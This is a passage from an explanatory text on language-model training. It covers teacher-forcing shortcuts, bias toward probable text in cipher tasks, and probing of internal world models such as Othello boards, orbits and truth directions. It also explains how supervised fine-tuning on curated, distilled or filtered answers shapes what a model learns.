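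Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 of these puzzles, including Mamba, which uses a different architecture from most language models, and a pretrained GPT-2 Large. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they got about 50% right with two arms and 20% with five, no better than choosing an arm at random.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the cause is teacher forcing, which puts the earlier points of the correct path in the model's input. To predict the fourth point, the model only has to find the link that starts at the third. It learns this lookup quickly, and after that the later points provide no further training signal about the route as a whole. Only the first step still does, and predicting it correctly requires tracing the entire arm back from the goal. A partly correct method for doing so scores no better than a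 guess. They call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

Three further results support this explanation:

- When the experimenters supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.
- When the training answers ran backwards from goal to start, even models trained from scratch solved the puzzle.
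- When meaningless placeholder tokens replaced the revealed part of the answer, most models could not learn even the training examples. On some easier puzzles, though, they learned a method that worked on new ones, and they mastered the points near the goal first.

So the models could have learned the method, but ordinary teacher forcing kept them from finding it. A model with the lowest possible loss would still get the first step right, but the experiment shows that gradient descent can get stuck well short of that minimum. It is much less clear how often this happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels might learn to write endings that follow from a backstory without learning to plan the backstory. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examines the puzzle, treats the Clever Hans account as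 a hypothesis and notes that training with placeholders did not work consistently.

### How one-token targets can favour planning ahead

Training a model to predict each token also shapes what it computes at earlier positions in the text. The model computes an internal state at every position, and its computation at later positions uses the states at earlier ones. The loss on the fiftieth token therefore depends partly on the state at the tenth position, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make that state more useful for predicting the fiftieth token.

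The LessWrong essay *next token prediction is a misleading term* argues that a model does not compute only what it needs for the next token. Training adds up the losses over all positions, so a feature that reduces the loss by 0.1 bits on each of the next 50 tokens reduces the total by 5 bits, which is more than a feature that removes one bit on the next token and nothing afterwards. The essay concludes that training will probably favor structures that help with many later tokens. The arithmetic makes this plausible, although some structures may be harder to learn.

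Anticipating later text can also help a model predict the very next token, because the people who wrote the corpus planned ahead. The essay compares the model to a spy who has to drive like an ordinary motorist. Avoiding U-turns helps, but the imitation is most convincing when the turns fit a route to some destination, because real drivers are going somewhere. Similarly, a poet who has settled on a rhyme chooses the earlier words of the line to lead up to it, so a model that can guess the rhyme will predict those words better.

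There is some evidence that models plan ahead. The essay describes a study of how a model writes rhyming poems. Anthropic researchers found internal features for words that rhyme with "rabbit" and "habit" before the model reached the end of the line, and altering those features changed what it wrote. The model had also been fine-tuned, so the finding does not show how much of this planning came from pretraining.

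The starfish puzzle is consistent with this account, because looking ahead reduces the loss only when later tokens would otherwise be hard to predict. In the puzzle, the model could easily look up each later point when it reached it, so preparing in advance brought no benefit.

Anticipating where a document is going lowers a model's loss in pretraining, but planning to steer the document somewhere more predictable does not. The text is fixed, so the model's predictions can't change which token comes next. When a developer trains the model on text it has generated itself, as in reinforcement learning, its outputs do affect later tokens, so training can favour steering.

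### Embers of autoregression

If pretraining rewards likely continuations, a model might favour likely text even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues tested this idea in a study published in 2024. They used a simple piece of probability theory to say where the trouble should appear. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output given an input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

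The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how probable the output is as text. Decoding a cipher has one right answer, so in principle the first factor is zero for every other output and the second has no effect. But a trained model never estimates the first factor perfectly, so several candidates remain possible, and the model tends to favor those that are more probable as text.

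This argument led to three predictions. Models should do better when the right answer is likely text. They should do better on tasks that are common on the internet than on rare tasks of equal difficulty, because less practice makes the first factor noisier. Unlikely inputs should sometimes cause errors too, though less often than unlikely outputs.

McCoy and colleagues set 11 tasks, mostly with 100 examples for each condition, to five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. Many of the tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains why these ciphers are so useful for the purpose: a shift's difficulty has little to do with how often people use it. A shift of 13 is common because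 internet forums use it to hide spoilers, while a shift of 12 is rare and no harder. The likely answers were sentences from a news site, and the unlikely ones were altered sentences with their words shuffled. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
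| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages for each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13), and under 3% for every other shift. All five models were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer online. When they counted words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are the numbers people write most often.

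GPT-4 mistakenly decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a coded message saying that some names "were chanted for security reasons". Given a set of messages that each contained one unexpected word like this, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. When asked to decode a message with a shift of 10, which is rare, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula predicts this when the first factor carries almost no information and only the second is left.

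The study has limits, most of which McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. They claim that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its scores, but the pattern remained. They did not test people on the same material, and people also find improbable sentences harder to process. They expect similar effects in any system that learns from the statistics of text, so the results do not show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause. But the results mostly supported the three predictions, which came from an analysis of what pretraining rewards.

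### What later tests found

The bias towards likely text persists in a reasoning model, which suggests that it doesn't come only from a lack of effort or of training on the task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more intermediate reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

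The effect of task rarity had mostly faded. The model scored 100% when it made acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, a much rarer task. Some of the old gap reappeared on harder material, such as when the model had to sort a list of words that all began with "i". McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter because the model favors likelier text within its working, and because it favors lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer.

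An anecdote fits the second suggestion. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the open reasoning model DeepSeek R1 decoded a cipher correctly but kept treating its result as doubtful because the output "does not make sense in English". That check is sensible for most messages but gets in the way when the message really is nonsense. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern with code. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) describes a test with 1,681 pairs of numbers to compare, using programs in both a standard form and an unexpected one. GPT-5 used more tokens on the unexpected form and still scored lower, and a higher token limit did not solve the problem.

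In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters, for which no shift is the right answer. They measured the probability each model assigned to each of the 26 possible shifts. Every model assigned clearly higher probabilities to some shifts than others, and the pattern differed from model to model. The result shows that the underlying bias was still present in recent small models, but because these were not reasoning models, it doesn't show how much of the bias survives long reasoning.

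The largest gaps between common and rare tasks come from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. In five obscure languages, no model solved more than about 11% in any language, even with documentation, error messages and several attempts. Public code in these languages is 340 to 60,000 times scarcer than in Python. But their inventors also made them difficult on purpose. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. The gap therefore reflects both rarity and difficulty, a problem that the shift ciphers avoid.

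A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models run and test their code without limit. GPT-5.4, which had solved almost nothing in the first study, now averaged 99.7% across four of the languages. In the two languages where long programs are hardest to manage, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. When the experimenters banned this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. A human programmer would probably take the same shortcut, so the drop is weak evidence of a bias inherited from pretraining. It does show that a model can score poorly on rare text and still be able to solve the problem, provided it can write mostly in a language that is common in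 its corpus.

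## What a model comes to represent by learning to predict text

Although pretraining rewards only likely text, some text is very hard to predict without working out whatever produced it.

### Why good prediction might require tracking the source

Suppose a document contains the earlier multiplication with its answer, "347 × 28 = 9716", and each digit is a token. A model that treats all ten digits as equally likely has a loss of 3.3 bits on each digit of the answer, or about 13 bits in total, while a model that can multiply has almost no loss. Memorizing answers helps only with small numbers, since there are over eight billion multiplication problems with two five-digit numbers, and any corpus is likely to contain few of them.

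A record of a chess game is another example. Suppose it begins "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bx", where "Bx" means that a bishop captures something. The next square must be a6 or c6, because one of White's bishops is still boxed in and the other, on b5, can capture only on those two squares. The letters alone don't reveal this, and the same position can arise from moves in a different order, so a predictor needs to keep track of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess games. The model predicted legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to track the position.

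Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has claimed that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a 2026 survey, makes the weaker claim that next-token prediction on varied enough data may implicitly teach a model how things change and respond to actions. It adds that further training on records of actions and their results improves this ability.

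The argument shows that a model with a very low loss must use information about the source, but not what form that information takes. In the multiplication, 350 × 28 is 9,800, so the answer probably starts with 9, and 7 × 8 is 56, so it must end in 6. A model could combine many shortcuts like these without ever multiplying the way children learn at school, so researchers have to look inside it to find out what it does. Nikankin and colleagues found that a language model doing arithmetic relied on such a "bag of heuristics", a result cited in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

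### Probing and intervention

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each position, every layer adds its output to a list of numbers called the residual stream, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final values. Researchers usually start with a probe to find out whether these internal states contain information about some property, such as the positions of the pieces in a chess game. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the internal states. Researchers record those states while the model processes many texts for which they know the right answer, train the probe on them, and test it on new texts. The simplest kind, a linear probe, can only take weighted sums of the numbers, so it can do little computation of its own.

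A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two ways a probe can succeed without reading a board representation that the model uses. The internal states might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might learn the rules of the game in its own training and compute the board from the moves. Or the model might represent the board, while the probe relies on other information that the model doesn't use.

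Williams counts a resemblance between a system's internal states and something in the world as representation only if the system uses the resemblance and this use explains the system's success. Resemblances alone are easy to find. For instance, when several language models read the names of colours, the pattern of similarities among their internal states roughly matches the way people perceive the colours. Such a match may be a coincidence, or it may exist only because people use colour words in ways that mirror the colours, so that the model is really exploiting the pattern in the words.

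Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by editing the model's internal state. They make the edit partway through the computation, for example so that the probe's output for one square of the board changes from "black" to "white", then run the remaining layers and check the predictions. If the predictions now fit a board with a white disc on that square, the later layers depend on the edited part of the state. If the predictions stay the same, either the probe was reading something the model doesn't use, or the model has a second copy of the information that the edit missed.

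### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a board game for two players, who place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" does not include these colour changes, so a reader has to work them out to know which moves are legal next.

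Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each token named a square, and the model was never given the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that the model was not just recalling games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. This copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

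The probes then had to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes failed. Othello-GPT's internal states record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, and linear probes for ownership are almost perfect. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

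In the most important step, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the model's internal state at the latest move until their probe's reading changed to a different disc there. The next layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit in every later layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted every missing or extra move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, they created boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have been in the model's training data. The averages there were 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

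These edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT's predictions depend on an internal record of the board. A 2024 analysis cited by Vafa and colleagues found a collection of local rules that help compute this record. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs are already on B4 and C4, and it pushes the record for B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". The rule applies only to that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the result. The analysis could not rule out that the model also contains a more general method. Even so, a model can evidently use a good record of the board without having anything like a compact version of the rules.

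### Belief states

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but a reader of ordinary text is usually less certain about its source. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical theory of prediction to work out what an ideal predictor would keep track of when the source is uncertain.

Their simplest example is a source that endlessly repeats a three-step cycle: a 0, a 1, and then a random digit. Someone who starts reading partway through knows the cycle but not which step comes next. The theory calls the reader's probabilities for the possible steps a belief state. After each token, the reader rules out the steps that could not have produced it, reweights the others by how likely they made it, and moves everything forward by one step. Different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the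 next token:

| Digits so far | Which step comes next | Next digit | Digit after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random digit, for certain | 0 or 1, equally likely | Always 0 |
| 10 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 in three cases out of four |

A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could in principle discard the difference between these two cases and recompute it later. Shai and colleagues predicted that trained models would keep the difference.

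They tested this on two more complicated sources. For one of them, which has three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. They trained a transformer on the source's output, then looked for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional residual stream using linear regression, which reads off quantities as a linear probe reads off categories. They found the fractal in a two-dimensional slice. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which text.

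The other source produces two random digits followed by a third that depends on whether the two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the model's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The model had therefore kept distinctions it did not need for predicting the next token. These showed up only when the experimenters combined all the layers, and the last layer alone no longer had them.

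Shai and colleagues did not edit these states, so their results show that the information is present but not that the model uses it to predict. What a model represents may also depend on the network's design, not only on the training objective. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares networks trained to predict the movement of a point wandering across a grid towards a target. In transformers, the first stage of processing extracted the point's position relative to the target and the time left, and later layers turned these into predictions. Recurrent networks, an older design, predicted just as well without forming that separate stage.

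### From a country to its capital

Artificial sources make experiments easier to interpret, but language models learn from ordinary text. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, answers a question about the capital of Poland after seeing one example about France. They converted the residual stream into token probabilities after each layer, as if that layer were the last. The most likely token was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. One part of layer 19 caused the change by adding a list of numbers to the residual stream.

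Merullo and colleagues inserted the same numbers from the Polish question while the model was reading the nonsense text "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The obvious next word is "China", and the text has nothing to do with capitals. After the insertion, the most likely next word became "Beijing".

The method was unreliable. On average, it raised the correct capital from about the tenth most likely token to the third, and it ranked the capital first 21.3% of the time. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect. Usually the country's own name remained the most likely token, though sometimes a wrong city appeared, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium had learned only weak links between some countries and their capitals, particularly for countries people seldom write about. Their other results fit this explanation. The intervention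 failed for only about 20% of US states, and a similar one that capitalizes words, which requires no rare facts, failed about 4% of the time.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar intervention on GPT-J, a larger model. The model continued "A couple years ago I visited Belarus, and I was in" with "Minsk" when a country-to-capital vector was added. Merullo and colleagues' method worked less well for capitals in GPT-J than in GPT-2 Medium, so the details of the intervention matter.

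If the same numbers change Poland to Warsaw and China to Beijing, the model must store at least some countries and capitals in a regular arrangement instead of as unrelated pairs. This arrangement could be a map of the world, but it could also be a pattern among words, since much simpler models that learned only from which words occur together had a similar regularity. The intervention shows that GPT-2 Medium can use the arrangement, but it doesn't show which of these the arrangement is.

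### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between bodies that depends on their masses and the distance between them, and the same law applies to problems that Kepler's could not solve. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

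Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of positions, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next token almost perfectly on new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. To find out what the model had learned, the researchers fine-tuned it on small amounts of data for related tasks and examined its predictions for the rest. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples of the force on a planet should have been enough for it to calculate the other forces.

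After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five separate samples produced five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one of the bodies, so the force did not depend on the distance between the bodies. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

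The orbit model could predict so well because a model can find the next position by fitting a curve to the orbit, without working out the forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) partly defends transformers by tracing some of the failure to the tokens. Two neighbouring positions can get different tokens, which the model initially treats as unrelated, so it has to learn from data which positions are close together. The model that Vafa and colleagues released had only partly learned this. A linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

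Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler simulations with exact coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors did not accumulate. When a model received 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, the probes recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. They used only probes, so they did not show that either kind uses the quantity they found to make its predictions. Their result also supports part of the original criticism. Language models have long contexts, and in this experiment the long-context models represented the ellipse better than the force and made better predictions, so training for low loss did not favor learning the force.

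Vafa and colleagues found a similar limit in Othello. When they fine-tuned models to report the whole board, the models often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. They also fine-tuned models on new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and measured how often a model gave the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. Pretraining on Othello improved this score for four kinds of network but not for the transformer, which scored 0.703 with pretraining and 0.708 without.

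This result is compatible with the editing experiment. Li and colleagues showed that a model uses its record of the board to choose legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues showed that the record is incomplete and that the model doesn't readily use it for other purposes.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why the model's record of the board is more accurate for some squares than others. The loss on the next token directly improves the record of squares that affect which moves are legal next. It doesn't measurably improve the record of the other squares, but two indirect effects do. First, the loss on later tokens favours tracking a square that becomes relevant several moves later, just as it favours planning ahead. Second, the model applies the same parameters at every position, so it also tracks a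 square at positions where the square doesn't matter. Rofin and colleagues' probes recovered the currently irrelevant squares less accurately than the relevant ones, but still better than chance.

The indirect effects matter for language too. When Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on children's stories and blocked the influence of later tokens on earlier internal states, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes recovered simple grammar from the blocked models about as well as from the unblocked ones, so the blocked models had presumably lost something more complex.

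### Directions for truth

Tracking whether statements are true could also help a language model predict text because, for instance, a correction or another mistake is more likely after a false claim. In 2024 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes can separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones. Such a probe finds what researchers call a truth direction, along which the model's internal states for true statements lie further than those for false ones. Marks and Tegmark probed states that earlier tests had shown to influence the model's output, and the directions they found also worked on new topics and sentence structures.

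Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the truth direction depends on the layer. In a Llama model with 32 layers, probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 gave the wrong answer almost every time. A probe that had learned only whether the city and the country belong together would make the same mistake. In the middle layers, probes trained on the simple statements also worked on negated ones.

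The direction also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They trained one probe on claims about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". It scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. True and false sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", separated well in the later layers, but those with two or three operations were mostly mixed together.

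Starting the prompt with even a short instruction, "Is the following correct?", made the truth direction for simple factual claims almost perpendicular to the one found without it. With the instruction, some probes also worked better on subjects they hadn't been trained on. One trained only on two-step sums separated true from false claims about cities with a score of 0.96, but did so only weakly without an instruction.

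There is thus good evidence that models encode something closely related to truth for simple facts, but not that they contain one general marker of truth. Poulis and colleagues did not edit the directions they found or compare them with the models' answers. They probed only the last token, and a linear probe might miss information stored there in a more complicated way. Their models had at most nine billion parameters. All the models had also been fine-tuned, which can change how a model encodes truth, so the results do not show what pretraining alone produces.

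### Accurate states and false sentences

Pretraining never scores an internal state directly. A state persists because it helps the model predict tokens, or because it shares parameters with something that does. The counterfactual test from biology applies here. If Othello-GPT's record of the board had been wrong about a square that decides whether a move is legal, its predictions would have been worse, so training selected for getting that square right. Training did not select for the correct force in the orbit example, because a well-fitted ellipse would have predicted the next position at least as well. When several internal methods predict equally well, which one the model learns depends on other things, such as the tokens, the context length and the network's design.

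In Othello, an accurate internal state always favours a correct output, because the training games contain no illegal moves. Ordinary text, however, contains false statements. A character in a novel who lies about the capital of Australia, for example, might name Sydney or Melbourne, but not Canberra. Having one internal state that tracks the right answer and another that tracks the lie helps a model predict this line, and the more accurate those states are, the more probability the model can give to a false sentence. Pretraining can therefore favour accuracy inside the model while selecting outputs only for how well they match what people wrote.

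As in the example of Poland's capital, pretraining also favours accuracy only about facts that leave a trace in the text. A state that links Poland with Warsaw might be about Poland itself or only about the words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) addresses a version of this question.

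## Fine-tuning on example answers

Developers who want true answers from a base model can change the text it learns from or how training scores its output. Supervised fine-tuning changes the text. The model still learns to predict the next token, but in a much smaller collection of conversations in which an assistant answers well.

### The same loss on a new corpus

Every example follows a fixed layout, in which special tokens mark where the user's message and the assistant's answer begin and end. The model processes the whole conversation, but usually only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, express this with a factor, here called m, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others:

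loss = −Σ m × log₂ q(next token)

If m were 1 everywhere, this would be the pretraining loss. Suppose the user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the example answer is "Canberra", followed by the token that ends the assistant's turn. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 1/4 and then the end token 1/2 has a loss of 2 + 1 = 3 bits, regardless of how well it predicted the question.

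A base model given only a question may go on to write more questions. Fine-tuning on examples with an end token after the answer makes the model more likely to stop there.

Even when the loss covers only the answer, gradient descent still adjusts how the model processes the parts of the question that help it predict the answer. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also includes the question's tokens in the loss, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes separate weights for the question and the answer.

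According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), about a million prompts are enough for an excellent result, and the training steps are usually 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining, partly to preserve what the model has already learned. The scoring formula is the same, so the best-scoring model still gives each answer the probability it has in the training text, but that text no longer includes novels, forum threads or multiple-choice options.

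### Selection in the data and selection in the model

People often choose example answers because they are correct, so the data is selected for truth. Training would select for truth in the model only if its updates strengthened a way of answering because it produces true answers. But a supervised update depends only on how well the model's predictions match the example.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make this precise by rewriting the update as a kind of reinforcement learning. Let y* be the example answer, q(y) the probability the model gives to a whole answer y, and ∇ the direction in which to change the parameters to raise a quantity fastest. Then

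∇ log q(y*) = Σ q(y) × [r(y) / q(y)] × ∇ log q(y)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and r(y) is 1 if y matches the example exactly and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side describes a model that writes answer y with probability q(y) and receives r(y) as its reward. Dividing by q(y) makes up for how rarely the model would write the example on its own.

If the example is "Canberra is the capital", then "The capital is Canberra" gets no reward, just like a false answer. Training on the example probably makes the other wording more likely too, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Wu and colleagues think dividing by q(y) gives unlikely examples too much influence. Their corrected method raised a small model's average on five mathematics tests from 15.9 to 31.6, while the ordinary method raised it to 18.0. The correction changes how much each example counts, but r(y) still depends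 only on whether the wording matches the example.

The counterfactual test gives the same split result here as it did for Poland's capital in pretraining. A change in the facts would alter the updates only if the people choosing the examples noticed it and replaced the answers. If they are careful, their examples follow the facts more closely than web text does, but the facts still affect the model only through the text. Three cases show how much this matters in practice.

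### A false answer in a curated set

Suppose one of a thousand example answers names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the model assigns a probability of 99% to "Canberra" and 1% to "Sydney". As in pretraining, the wrong example has about a hundred times the effect of a correct one, because the model gave it a low probability. Whether it does lasting harm depends on the step size, the number of passes through the data and the other examples.

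Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested much larger amounts of error. They started with nearly 7,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and used a program to insert realistic mistakes, such as multiplying instead of dividing. They varied the kind of mistake, its position, the share of examples affected, and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. This gave 361 training sets, including one with no errors.

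A base model with one billion parameters scored 43.6% after training on the correct solutions, counting a question as correct if either of two attempts was right. When every example contained mistakes, the average fell to 13.8%, and in the worst case the model got almost nothing right. The questions and layout stayed the same, so the drop is what one would expect if training strengthens whatever the examples contain. Further training with rewards for correct final answers raised the average to about 60%, close to the result of the same training after correct examples.

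### Answers copied from a stronger model

Writing good answers by hand is slow. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes two main ways to automate it. Developers can take answers from a stronger model, which is called distillation, or from the model they are training. Of the twelve collections that Wang and colleagues compared in 2023, seven contained answers from other language models.

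When the stronger model is wrong, distillation moves the student model towards the same mistake, so developers often discard answers that fail a check. Yu, Liang and colleagues measured the effect of this filtering in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026). They had a fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A program sorted the solutions by final answer into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect. They then trained several models on one group or the other.

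Models trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on correct ones. Training on incorrect solutions even raised one base model's accuracy on the problems those solutions got wrong, from about 13% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on the correct solutions.

This seems to conflict with the damage in Misra and colleagues' experiment. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of error differ. A long solution with a wrong final answer can still consist mostly of sound steps, and different solutions go wrong in different places, so the pattern they share is a sensible way of working. Misra and colleagues repeatedly inserted one kind of mistake into short solutions, so the mistake became part of the shared pattern. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) supports this explanation. Wrong final answers and altered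 digits did little harm to training, but changes in the order and presence of whole steps had a large effect.

Filtering for correctness can also remove useful material, because correct solutions come mostly from easier problems. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 collected solutions scored 50.0% on the AIME 2025 competition, while one trained on only the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3%. This is weak evidence, because the unfiltered set was more than twice as large and the difference in scores amounts to two of the competition's 30 problems.

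In these experiments, the models' gains depended little on whether the example solutions reached the correct answer. The models learned a way of working through problems that often led to correct answers, and most of the wrong solutions used it too.

### The model's own answers, kept only when correct

Developers can also have the model answer each question several times, discard the answers that fail a check, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest. *Agent Q* (2024) calls this reinforced fine-tuning.

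When a model is fine-tuned on its own correct answers, any systematic change comes from the filter that removed the incorrect ones. If the developers kept every answer, the model's probabilities would already match the training text, so the loss would already be as low as it could be and the updates would average out to zero. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are correct. Filtering makes each correct answer 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as frequent as before, and training moves the model towards those frequencies.

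The counterfactual test now gives a different result. If an answer had been wrong, the filter would have removed it, and the model would not have been trained on it. The procedure as a whole therefore selects for correct answers, although the supervised update is the same as before. More exactly, it selects for whatever the filter checks, so a wrong answer that matches an error in the answer key would also pass.

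Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers would change it a great deal even if the answers were not filtered, because the two models give different answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the special case of reward-based training in which every example has a reward of 1 and the examples do not depend on the model being trained. Training on filtered answers gives the model no examples of what to avoid, and *Agent Q* reports that this method tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning.

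### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If a base model can improve by imitating wrong solutions, it must already have had much of the ability it needed. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training mainly shows it which format to use with people. If so, fine-tuning should need only a small number of examples.

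In one study, researchers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Of the examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and removed those that were very short, very long or written in the first person. Highly rated answers may tend to be accurate, but none of these rules tests for accuracy.

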